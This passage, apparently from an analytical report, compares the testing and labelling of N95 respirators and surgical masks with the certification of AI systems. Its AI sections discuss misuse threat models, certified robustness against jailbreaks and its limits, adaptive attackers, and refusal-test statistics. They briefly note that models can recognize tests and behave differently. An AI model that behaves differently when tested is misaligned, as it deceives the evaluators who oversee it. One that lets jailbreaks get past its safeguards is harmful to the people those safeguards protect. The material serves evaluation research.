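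By Sipkens and colleagues' formula, the new pass marks are stricter than the ones they replaced, even though the numbers are much lower, at least for masks like those in the data. A salt score of 80 percent corresponds to about 98.2 percent on latex, and 85 percent to about 98.6 percent. A mask that only just met the old requirement for the highest grade would score 77 percent on salt and would now fail even the lowest grade.

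The European standard requires the bacterial test but no test with particles smaller than a micrometer (Nelson Labs, *Medical Face Mask Tests and Requirements*, 2025), so European buyers don't get a fine-particle score.

### Leakage, which no filter test measures

In all these tests, technicians clamp or seal the material in place so that all the air has to go through it. When someone wears a mask, some air leaks around its edges. The US standard for medical masks expressly excludes this leakage from its scope.

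A technician uses a fit test to measure how well a mask seals against the face. While the wearer talks, bends and turns their head, an instrument measures the concentration of particles outside and inside the mask. The outside concentration divided by the inside concentration is called the fit factor, and OSHA requires at least 100 for a disposable N95.

Dardas, Serra Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *A simple surgical mask modification to pass N95 respirator-equivalent fit testing standards*, reported a median fit factor of 3 for ordinary surgical masks and 201 for N95s. A fit factor of 3 means that the air inside the mask contains a third as many of the counted particles as the air outside. Both medians come from only five people, all investigators on the study, and they recorded the instrument's maximum reading, "200+", as 201. The difference is so large that the small sample hardly matters.

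In the main experiment, 40 health care workers wore the same type of surgical mask with two rubber bands pressing its edges against the face to close the gaps. The median fit factor rose to 186, and 31 of the 40 passed. When they wore the bands in the wrong place, the median was 5 and only four passed. The filter material was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the seal.

Dardas and colleagues concluded that rubber bands can bring both the seal and the "protective ability" of a surgical mask up to the level of an N95. The evidence on the seal is good, but the claim about protection is doubtful. They noted that N95s and surgical masks both have to filter at least 95 percent of fine particles, and inferred that surgical masks fall short mainly because they lack a seal. However, the N95 requirement was for salt particles and the surgical mask requirement was for latex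 ones, so the two 95 percent figures aren't equivalent.

A mask can pass some fit tests with a mediocre filter, just as it can pass a filter test with a terrible seal. If the instrument had counted everything that came through the filter, a fit factor of 186 would mean that the filter let through at most about 0.5 percent, but the best surgical mask in the 2017 comparison let through 12 percent of the salt. Fit testers can be set to count a narrow range of particles so that penetration through the filter affects the result as little as possible. That probably explains the high readings.

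Oberg and Brosseau measured filter and fit on the same models. Two men and two women wore each of the five masks with the best filters. These are the results when a researcher helped them put the mask on:

| Mask | Bacterial efficiency, as reported by the maker | Efficiency on the salt test | Average fit factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | At least 99% | 96% | 8.6 |
| D | At least 99% | 94% | 3.0 |
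| G | At least 99% | 90% | 6.4 |
| F | At least 96% | 71% | 3.8 |
| I | At least 99% | 68% | 6.7 |

Mask D had the second-best filter but the worst fit, perhaps because its ear loops left little room for adjustment. Mask I had the weakest filter of the five but fitted better than three of the others. None of the five had a fit factor close to 100.

### Combining filter and leak

Suppose that a share L of the inhaled air leaks in around the edge, and that the filter lets through a share P of the particles in the rest. The total share of particles that reaches the wearer is then

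T = L + (1 − L) × P

For an N95 with a leak of 10 percent (L = 0.10, P = 0.05), T is again 14.5 percent. If a good seal reduces the leak to 1 percent, T falls to about 6 percent.

Suppose a surgical mask has a leak of 30 percent and a filter that lets through 30 percent of the particles that reach it. T is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30, or 51 percent, so the mask stops about half of the particles. These values are illustrative and weren't measured together on one mask, but both are plausible. Oberg and Brosseau put the leakage of surgical masks at 10 to 40 percent, and the surgical masks in the 2017 comparison let through 12 to 45 percent of the salt.

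The box gives a bacterial score of 99 percent. Someone who used that score for the filter's share would set P = 0.01 and get 30.7 percent instead of 51. That might be a fair estimate for droplets of 3 micrometers, but it would be much too low for fine particles, entirely because the score came from the wrong test.

The formula treats L and P as independent, which isn't quite true. A second identical layer would cut the filter's penetration from 30 to 9 percent and, with the same leak, bring T down to about 36 percent. But the mask would also be harder to breathe through, which tends to push more air out at the edges. If the leak rose to 40 percent, T would be about 45 percent, erasing most of the benefit. To capture such effects, a laboratory has to test the whole product as people wear it. *Development of an animatronic headform test method* (Armistead, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) describes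 a test of this kind, using a mechanical head that breathes and moves. Leakage around poorly fitting medical masks and face coverings reduced total filtration by up to 32 percent.

### Reading a percentage with its test conditions

NIOSH's salt test is the most demanding of the filter tests described here, but its results depend on conditions that a buyer may never hear about. Corbin and colleagues tested 2,369 respirators from 221 production lots with and without the conditioning that NIOSH requires beforehand, a day in warm, humid air. For most lots, conditioning made no difference to whether they passed. Three lots clearly passed only without it, as expected of a step meant to expose weak filters, but three others clearly passed only with it. The lot that improved the most took more than six hours in humid air to do so, which means a nurse who put on a new respirator from that lot would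 have had less protection than the test result suggested for most of a shift.

NIOSH also loads the filter with 200 milligrams of salt. Corbin and colleagues estimated that a filter would need more than 1,000 hospital shifts to collect that much material, and they suggested reconsidering the requirement for health care. The requirement makes sense for a foundry, but a single test cannot be realistic for both workplaces.

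A filtration percentage is therefore of little use unless a buyer knows what the filter was tested against and under what conditions. Without those details, the buyer can't compare it with another product's score or judge whether it applies to the hazard at hand. The same is true of the percentage of harmful requests that an AI model refuses. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra refused requests on a single benchmark anywhere from rarely to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model variant.

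## Defining the threat and testing an AI system against it

NIOSH can describe the salt aerosol in its N95 test in one line. Someone testing an AI system has to specify more, because the harm often depends on what the user wants, what they already know and how long they keep trying.

### Eight fields of a testable claim

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, with what access, skill and effort, and by what route. A claim has eight fields, which are these five plus the harm itself, the model version and the active safeguards. The table fills them in for two invented claims, one about misuse and one about an accident. The misuse claim takes its actor, skill level and budget from a sample threat model in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. In the accident claim, a pharmacy uses a model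 to count tablets in photographs.

| Field | Misuse claim | Accident claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Many deaths from a known pathogen | A patient gets the wrong number of tablets |
| Actor | A small group that wants to cause the harm | A pharmacy assistant who means no harm |
| Access | Ordinary paid accounts | The pharmacy's own software, one photograph at a time |
| Skill | At most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | Trained in pharmacy, with no knowledge of AI |
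| Effort | About $15,000 and 200 hours with the model | 300 photographs a day, with a few seconds' attention to each |
| Route | The model coaches the group through laboratory techniques it couldn't otherwise master | The model miscounts overlapping tablets and the assistant accepts the count |
| Model version | The exact release and its reasoning setting | The exact release and its reasoning setting |
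| Active safeguards | Refusal training, filters on requests and answers, account checks | A scale that weighs the tablets and flags a mismatch |

The claim is then that this version, with these safeguards on, will not lead to this harm by this route when this actor uses it in this way. If one field changes, the old test may no longer apply. If the group gets the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the filters and account checks are gone. If the pharmacy's scale breaks, a miscount reaches the patient unless the assistant notices it.

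Some fields mean different things in the two claims. Effort measures determination in the misuse claim, but in the accident claim it measures exposure, or how many chances the error has to occur. Greater skill raises the risk from the would-be attacker in the misuse claim but lowers the risk from the pharmacy assistant in the accident claim.

The most direct way to test the misuse claim would be to recruit people with undergraduate training, give half of them the model, and compare how far the two halves get with harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. Researchers call this a human uplift study. Such studies are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In the sample by McCaslin and colleagues, the model answers troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. The sample justifies this choice by citing experts who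 regard troubleshooting as a necessary step that takes very specific knowledge. Inferring from these answers whether the model would help a novice is like inferring from a salt test whether a filter stops bacteria, because in both cases the testers did not try the thing they draw a conclusion about. But the inference about the model relies on expert opinion about what holds novices back, which is much less secure than the physics of filters.

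### Threat models in the developers' frameworks

Large AI developers describe their threat models in safety frameworks, which are public policies on how they will test for severe risks and limit them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection.

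The thresholds for biology refer to quite different actors. Anthropic's framework, in the version it replaced in February 2026, referred to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree, and at a higher level to moderately resourced state programs. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, named an individual with only introductory experience in biology. Google DeepMind wrote of "low to medium resourced actors". Microsoft used a four-step scale based on whether the model helps a PhD-level expert, someone with a general scientific education or a person with little skill.

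OpenAI and Meta also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI asked how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a model helped novices far more than a 2021 search engine could, but no more than a rival's model that anyone can download, it would cross OpenAI's threshold but might well stay below Meta's. A buyer therefore can't compare claims of being "below the threshold for biological weapons" across companies.

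In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organization SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

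On threat models, they found that nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four kinds of risk, and that most don't explain why they left others out. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. One of Meta's scenarios specifies the harm, the route and the effort by describing the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, either for much less than the black-market price or in a short time. xAI broke the path to a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Developers also set different thresholds for the size of the harm. xAI's is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

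No developer stated a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse in any of the twelve frameworks, so they had no equivalent of the N95's 95 percent. Stelling and colleagues gave "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of what was missing. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past the safeguards.

The overall scores deserve less weight than that finding. Anyone can check whether a framework contains a number, but the scores depend heavily on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them. They gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The researchers also graded what companies had written, not what they do, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

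### The closest thing to a worst-case test

An AI certifier would like a counterpart to NIOSH's salt test, an attack so strong that a system that withstands it will withstand all the others. The nearest equivalent comes from research on image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. An attacker can make a classifier misidentify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice.

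Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee against such changes. Their method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer, and p_B an upper bound for the runner-up. Then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the result, where

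R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. If the usual 0-to-255 pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 is enough to change 100 of them by about 30 each on the original scale, or 1,000 of them by about 9 each.

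The proof finds the worst case among all possible classifiers that give the top answer on 99 percent of the noisy copies, rather than searching for attacks. The worst case is the classifier whose share of top answers falls most when an attacker shifts the picture by a distance d. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). At d = 1 this is Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63 percent, which is still a majority. It reaches 50 percent at d = 1.16. Every real classifier with the same 99 percent does at least as well, so the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is bounding in the full sense, with a classifier as the worst case instead of a particle.

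The guarantee covers only this kind of change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would give a different answer, so the guarantee can't be extended beyond R. Turning the camera a little or putting a sticker on the object usually moves a picture much further than 1.16. The guarantee also means only that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong.

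Smoothing also reduces accuracy and takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 49 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, but for only 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds and covered a single picture, whereas NIOSH approves a respirator model once for everyone who buys it.

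### From pixels to words

Text needs a different kind of noise because a small random number can't be added to a word. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random selection of the user's tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), repeat this many times, and use the majority result to decide whether to refuse or comply. A token that an attacker has changed can affect only the runs in which the model sees it.

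Suppose a prompt has 20 words and the model sees 5 of them, chosen at random, in each run. If the attacker changes two words, about 55 percent of the runs contain neither of them. In the worst case, the model's answer changes in all the other runs, so the leading answer loses 45 points and the other answer gains 45. The lead therefore has to be more than about 90 points. If the model refuses in 99 percent of runs, its lead is 98 points and the guarantee holds against two changed words. With three changed words, about 60 percent of the runs contain at least one of them. That is more than half, so no lead is large enough.

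The rule in the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues appears to be wrong, so nobody should rely on a radius calculated with it. If P is the share of runs without a changed word, the argument above requires a lead of more than 2 − 2P, but their rule requires only 1 − 2P. For a four-word prompt with one word visible in each run, their rule would certify a majority of 55 to 45 against one changed word. But that word decides a quarter of the runs, so changing it could turn the majority into 30 to 70.

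Other work has found that a certificate's assumptions can fail in practice. SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak stops working completely once a given number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small open models and found that the success rate declines gradually instead. In one of their fits, about 10 percent of attacks still worked after ten characters had changed. They included this remaining rate in the formula, which makes the certificate more realistic but also dependent on the attacks they measured. They warn that the fitted curves may not apply to other models and attacks.

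Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, used attacks to test existing certificates on mixture-of-experts models, in which each input activates only some parts of the network. On one set of texts, more than 30 percent of the certificates were false, because a standard attack changed the model's answer within the region where the certificate guaranteed it would stay the same. They attribute this to changes in which parts are active. Their own method accounts for these changes and reduced violations to zero in one comparison.

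That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2019 theorem, which assumes nothing about how a classifier works inside. A model that switches between its parts is still a single function from inputs to answers. The fault may instead be in how the earlier methods estimate their probabilities, or in a mismatch between the voting system they certify and the model under attack. Whatever the cause, only actual attacks revealed the false certificates, which is a good reason to attack certified systems routinely.

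Conversations are harder still, since a user can adjust each message to the last reply. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) extend a guarantee for one turn to many. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, multiplication guarantees only 0.60 over ten turns and 0.08 over fifty. They get better figures by assuming that a conversation that is safe by a wide margin tends to stay safe. This assumption has to hold for every possible attacker, but in the experiments they estimated its strength by sampling. They state that the formal guarantee covers only small edits, such as a few changed characters, and doesn't cover attacks that work through meaning.

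A certificate can give a stronger guarantee when it covers a narrower threat. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) shows that text certificates become tighter when the threat model allows only one type of edit, such as insertions. Similarly, NIOSH's N series gives solid assurance about filters, but only if the air contains no oil.

All these certificates measure distance from a particular prompt, which limits how much they can support the misuse claim. The group in the table can write a new request instead of changing a few characters in a known one. Two requests can mean the same thing without sharing any words, and adding "not" can reverse a request's meaning. Prompts can be ordered by number of edits, as particles can be ordered by size, but that order has little to do with harm.

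### Attackers who adapt

People who want to misuse a model can study its safeguards and adapt their attacks, whereas the salt particles used to test a respirator filter don't change in response to the filter. Cohen and colleagues noted that many proposed defenses for image classifiers seemed to work until stronger attackers broke them, and Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern for language models. A tester can use only the attacks that exist at the time of the test, while an attacker starts from the finished defense and needs to find only one gap.

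The guarantees above deal with this by restricting the attacker. The image and conversation guarantees allow an attacker who adapts, but only within small edits. Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider a wider range of attacks, but assume that the attacker can't adjust to the random changes the defense makes. The misuse claim is about an attacker who can adapt freely and isn't limited to small edits, and none of these guarantees covers that attacker.

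Without a proof, the certifier has to rely on testers who try to break the system, and uses the fields for access, skill and effort to decide whom to hire and on what terms. If testers who know how the safeguards work have 200 hours to adapt to them and still fail, that is some evidence that a group with 200 hours would also fail. A failed attempt by testers who had one afternoon and no information is little evidence about anyone more persistent.

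### What a clean test result supports

Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5 percent when p is just under 0.01. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The same calculation gave 14 percent for NIOSH's 20 filters. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

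The calculation requires independent trials, and it applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the developer's staff wrote all 300 requests, the result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of request they tend to think of.

Even at a failure rate of 1 percent, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the failure rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. At the pharmacy, a 1 percent failure rate on 300 photographs a day would leave three wrong counts for the scale to catch.

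Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help or hinder the attacker. Suppose a safeguard always fails on 1 percent of requests and never on the rest. Sending one request 100 times has a 1 percent chance of success, the same as sending it once. Sending 100 different requests raises the chance of at least one success to 63 percent. Anyone who finds a request that works can share it with others, who will succeed every time.

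### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such clustering goes in current models. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers, all at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times.

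The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when each had to be right on four tries at each of the four variants (16 answers in all). This stricter requirement can also widen the gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right (63.0 percent against 92.4).

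If errors were independent, Astra's score of 97.8 percent on single tries would fall to about 70 percent if all 16 answers had to be right. It scored 92.4 percent because it mostly fails the same questions every time. Its score for getting a question right four times in a row was 97.5 percent, barely below its single-try score. Errors were close to independent across the variants of a question. For the pharmacy, this suggests that sending Astra the same photograph again would catch few mistakes, while spreading out the tablets and taking a new photograph might catch more. For a certifier, it means that 300 runs of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials.

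One way to handle this is to use statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use such models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a different body from NIOSH).

The benchmark also suggests that what people find hard is a poor guide to a model's worst case. The researchers ranked 19 types of task by difficulty for people and for models, and the two rankings were roughly opposite (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That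 variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11. Reviewers had carefully checked that all four followed the same logic. A tester who chose the variant that looked hardest could easily have picked one of the other three.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, often because objects were partly hidden or overlapping. Counting a pile of tablets is likely to cause the same errors. The reasoning setting also affects scores, but mostly on other tasks. When the researchers lowered the setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its 16-answer score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision. A certificate that names the model but not the setting could therefore be badly wrong about one kind of task and nearly right about another.

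The exam overstates how often models fail on ordinary material, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had gotten wrong. Individual human volunteers answered about 91 percent of the original questions correctly. The scores also count refusals as failures, and excluding refusals would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent. The gap between the two ways of scoring is what matters for certification, because the pharmacy needs a correct count every time and the single-try score is therefore the wrong one for its label.

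### What a test report should disclose

McCaslin and colleagues developed the most detailed reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies and research. Its 28 criteria cover benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report must name the type of actor, the route to misuse and the capability that would make that misuse possible. It must also identify the exact model version and the active safeguards, describe how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and give the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results.

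The entry on safeguards helps readers interpret a low score, which may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer. If it refuses, anyone who gets around the refusals also gets the knowledge. A developer who publishes only results with safeguards on can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Under the standard, a developer should also state which scores would settle whether the model has the capability being tested, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the worked example, a score below 60 percent on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, because even novices reach 60. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has them, so further tests are needed. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's system card contained no such statement.

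Publishing every detail of a test could help the people it is meant to guard against. Developers may therefore leave out sensitive details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently, so a certificate must also disclose whether the testers looked for signs of this and what they found.

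McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet every criterion in the standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed, provided that it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to several recent reports and found gaps in disclosure in all of them, most often in sample questions and in the details of how testers had prompted and equipped the model.

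Government bodies are working on more general guidance. NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. It wrote in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), followed in July. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or run tests in which people try to break a model's safeguards. A developer who wanted to support the misuse claim could use the document to run the troubleshooting benchmark, but would need other guidance to test the refusals and filters that the claim depends on.

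## Writing the label: conditions, exclusions and a specimen AI certificate

Most people who rely on a certified product see only the label, not the test report, so the certifier has to decide which conditions and limits belong on the label. NIOSH's label for an N95 is short, and most of it is about what the respirator can't do or what NIOSH hasn't checked.

### What is on an N95's label

In its application procedure for disposable respirators, NIOSH (2022) shows makers a sample label for an invented company, Double Wing Manufacturing. Under the company's name, address and telephone number is a statement that the approval applies "only in the following configuration". A table then gives four items for each model:

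- the approval number, which starts with TC-84A and which buyers can look up in NIOSH's public list
- the protection, here "N95", with a footnote that limits it to particles in air free of oil
- the model, here called "Whisper"
- a string of letters, ABCJMNOP, each standing for a caution or limitation

| Letter | Caution or limitation, in brief |
| --- | --- |
| A | Not for air with less than 19.5 percent oxygen |
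| B | Not for air that is immediately dangerous to life or health |
| C | Stay within the maximum concentrations that regulators set |
| J | Misuse or poor maintenance can injure or kill |
| M | Follow the workplace and mine safety rules on selection, fit, use and maintenance |
| N | Never substitute, modify, add or omit parts |
| O | See the user instructions |
| P | NIOSH does not evaluate respirators for use as surgical masks |

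Makers must copy NIOSH's wording for each caution exactly, and they may list only the cautions that apply. They therefore can't soften an awkward limit or hide it among irrelevant ones.

Caution A follows from how the device works. Ordinary air is about 21 percent oxygen, but in a storage tank another gas may have displaced much of it, and a worker who climbs in can pass out. A filter removes particles but adds no oxygen. Even a perfect filter with a perfect seal would not help that worker, so no test score could justify removing this caution.

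Caution P is about using a respirator as a surgical mask, which NIOSH hasn't examined. A surgical mask has to stop a spurt of blood from soaking through, and the salt test doesn't measure that. Some respirators would do well and others badly, but the NIOSH approval doesn't show which.

Caution P also warns hospitals not to assume that a respirator can do a surgical mask's job. This is the converse of NIOSH's tuberculosis warning, which told them that a surgical mask can't do a respirator's job. The FDA's public advice page, *Face Masks, Barrier Face Coverings, Surgical Masks, and Respirators for COVID-19*, also states that surgical masks are not respiratory protective devices. A buyer who knew only one of these warnings might rank all the products on a single scale, with the N95 as simply a better mask.

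Makers can add their own warnings, which sometimes say that a product doesn't work when nobody has checked whether it does. United States Mask's *Particulate Respirator N95 User Instructions* (2020), a leaflet for a model that NIOSH approved for the COVID-19 emergency, warns that the respirator "does not protect against the risk of contracting disease or infection". Taken literally, this is wrong. The same leaflet says that the filter stops at least 95 percent of oil-free particles, which include the particles that carry germs. The company probably meant that it couldn't promise the respirator would prevent infection. A nurse who believed the warning would have no reason to prefer the respirator to a surgical mask.

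### Caution S and the surgical N95

Caution S on the full label of a surgical N95 refers the user to special instructions. According to a NIOSH notice to users (2021), these instructions state that the respirator conforms to recognized standards for fluid resistance, flammability and biocompatibility (roughly, that the materials don't harm the body).

A buyer can learn little from the letter S alone, because NIOSH also uses it for other purposes, such as an unusual way of putting the respirator on or a model sold under another company's name. Caution P can also mislead buyers. Surgical N95s that the FDA cleared under an older procedure may still carry it, and lack the word "surgical" on the respirator itself, until the maker updates the packaging. The caution is accurate because the FDA, not NIOSH, did the evaluation, but a buyer could easily conclude that nobody had.

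The word "surgical" causes a more common misunderstanding. *Providing Clarity Regarding the Regulation of Respirators Used in Health Care Settings* (Coffey, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), an article from NIOSH, reports that people take it to mean better respiratory protection, but NIOSH applies the same requirements to surgical and ordinary N95s. Hospitals that believe they may buy only surgical N95s can run short in a pandemic while ordinary N95s are available. Experts outside the government have proposed dropping the designation.

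In tests that Coffey and colleagues summarize, all 11 ordinary N95 models met the flammability requirement, but only seven met the fluid resistance requirement. The word "surgical" is therefore useful to a surgeon, who may be splashed, but almost useless to a nurse on a tuberculosis ward, where the hazard is airborne. Coffey and colleagues also point out that a face shield worn over an ordinary N95 protects the whole face from splashes.

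### Why naming a disease brings more scrutiny

Before selling a new medical device, a maker often has to send the FDA a premarket notification with evidence that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2018) lifted this requirement for N95s worn by health care staff, subject to conditions. Under an agreement with NIOSH, the FDA relies largely on NIOSH's approval of these respirators.

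The exemption depends on what the maker claims. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, an N95 loses it if the maker intends it to prevent specific diseases or infections. It also loses it if the maker presents it as filtering specific amounts of viruses or bacteria, killing microbes, filtering surgical smoke or affecting allergies, or adds a coating unrelated to filtration. The maker can still make these claims, but has to submit its evidence to the FDA first.

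NIOSH's approval lets a maker print "N95" on a respirator but not "prevents tuberculosis", even though the N95 is the standard respirator for tuberculosis wards. The rule makes sense because the claims need different evidence, since "N95" describes how a filter performs in a test fixture, while preventing a disease also depends on the seal and the wearer. The usual tests with viruses and bacteria are also so easy to pass that a competitor's claim of "99.9% of viruses" would make a respirator accurately labeled "95%" look worse.

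A maker can mention a disease without promising to prevent it. In 2007 the FDA cleared a line of Inovel respirators. According to the record that Innolitics republishes, their stated use was that they "meet CDC Guidelines for TB Exposure Control". Inovel claimed only that the respirators met CDC's criteria for controlling tuberculosis exposure, and a laboratory can largely check that.

NIOSH also restricts the wording on packaging. It prohibits the phrase "NIOSH-Approved Flu Respirator" and trade names such as "H1N1 Respirator", which imply a use that NIOSH didn't assess. It allows "NIOSH-Approved P100 respirator; recommended by the approval holder for lacquer paints", because the reader can see that the approval comes from NIOSH and the recommendation from the maker.

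In April 2026, the FDA proposed to loosen its oversight further. Under its draft *Compliance Policy Regarding Premarket and Other Requirements* (2026), the agency would no longer prioritize enforcing many of its device rules for NIOSH-approved respirators. It cited NIOSH's oversight and its own review of five years of reports, which had found no safety problem. But the policy would not cover products whose makers suggest that they prevent a specific disease or filter viruses or bacteria.

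### A mask standard with a narrower promise

ASTM International, a private standards organization, publishes F2100, the US standard for medical masks. The current edition, *Standard Specification for Medical Face Masks* (2026), or F2100-26, dates from March 2026. It covers masks for source control (reducing what the wearer breathes or coughs out) and for protecting the covered part of the face from splashes.

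Besides fit, the standard does not cover masks for children, claims about killing microbes, or respirators, which it notes need NIOSH approval. Suppliers must provide instructions that help users choose between the grades, warn them about the product's limitations and explain when to replace the mask.

"Meets ASTM F2100" on a box of surgical masks looks much like "NIOSH Approved" on a box of respirators, but the supplier itself declares that the masks conform, whereas a government laboratory vouches for the respirators. ASTM International requires the supplier to have test results that support its declaration, but a buyer still needs to know who made the declaration to judge how far to trust it.

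### How many users read or understand the limits

In the best field study, very few people read the instructions. For *Respirator Donning in Post-Hurricane New Orleans* (2007), Cummings, Cox-Ganser and colleagues visited randomly chosen homes about six months after Hurricane Katrina and asked 538 residents to put on an N95 as they would for cleaning up mold. The packaging included written and illustrated instructions, but only 12 people (2 percent) looked at them. Only 24 percent put the respirator on properly, and 94 people wore it upside down.

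Some may have skipped the instructions because an interviewer was waiting. But among residents who had already worn a mask or respirator for real mold cleanup, only 19 percent named the maker's instructions as their main source of information, and 41 percent had used no information at all. In the trial, 58 percent of residents who had ever had a fit test put the N95 on properly, compared with 18 percent of the others. Training probably explains part of the gap, though people who get fit tests may also differ in other ways.

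Healthcare staff often don't know how a mask differs from a respirator. For *Voices from the frontline*, researchers interviewed workers at South African clinics that treat tuberculosis. Many couldn't explain why staff wore N95s while coughing patients wore masks. One nurse thought it was because staff spend more time in the clinic. The review *Face masks* reports that during the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, 32.5 percent of doctors and 48.7 percent of nurses thought a simple mask was enough to prevent infection.

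In *Practice among Healthcare Workers Regarding the Use of Respiratory Protective Equipment*, 35.8 percent of 162 health workers at one hospital believed surgical masks and N95s were equally effective at preventing illnesses like COVID-19. Their belief is more defensible than it looks, because clinical trials have not confirmed the N95's laboratory advantage in practice, as Bessesen, Rattigan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Outpatient healthcare personnel knowledge and attitudes towards infection prevention measures*.

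In *Knowledge, Attitudes, Practices, and Perceived Usability of Respirators Among Thai Healthcare Personnel*, Wangsan, Sapbamrer and colleagues (2025) found that only about 12 percent of 479 staff at a university hospital in Thailand knew that surgical masks are not respirators. More than 90 percent correctly identified N95s and similar products as respirators. Many may have used "respirator" for anything worn over the nose and mouth, in which case the question partly measured vocabulary.

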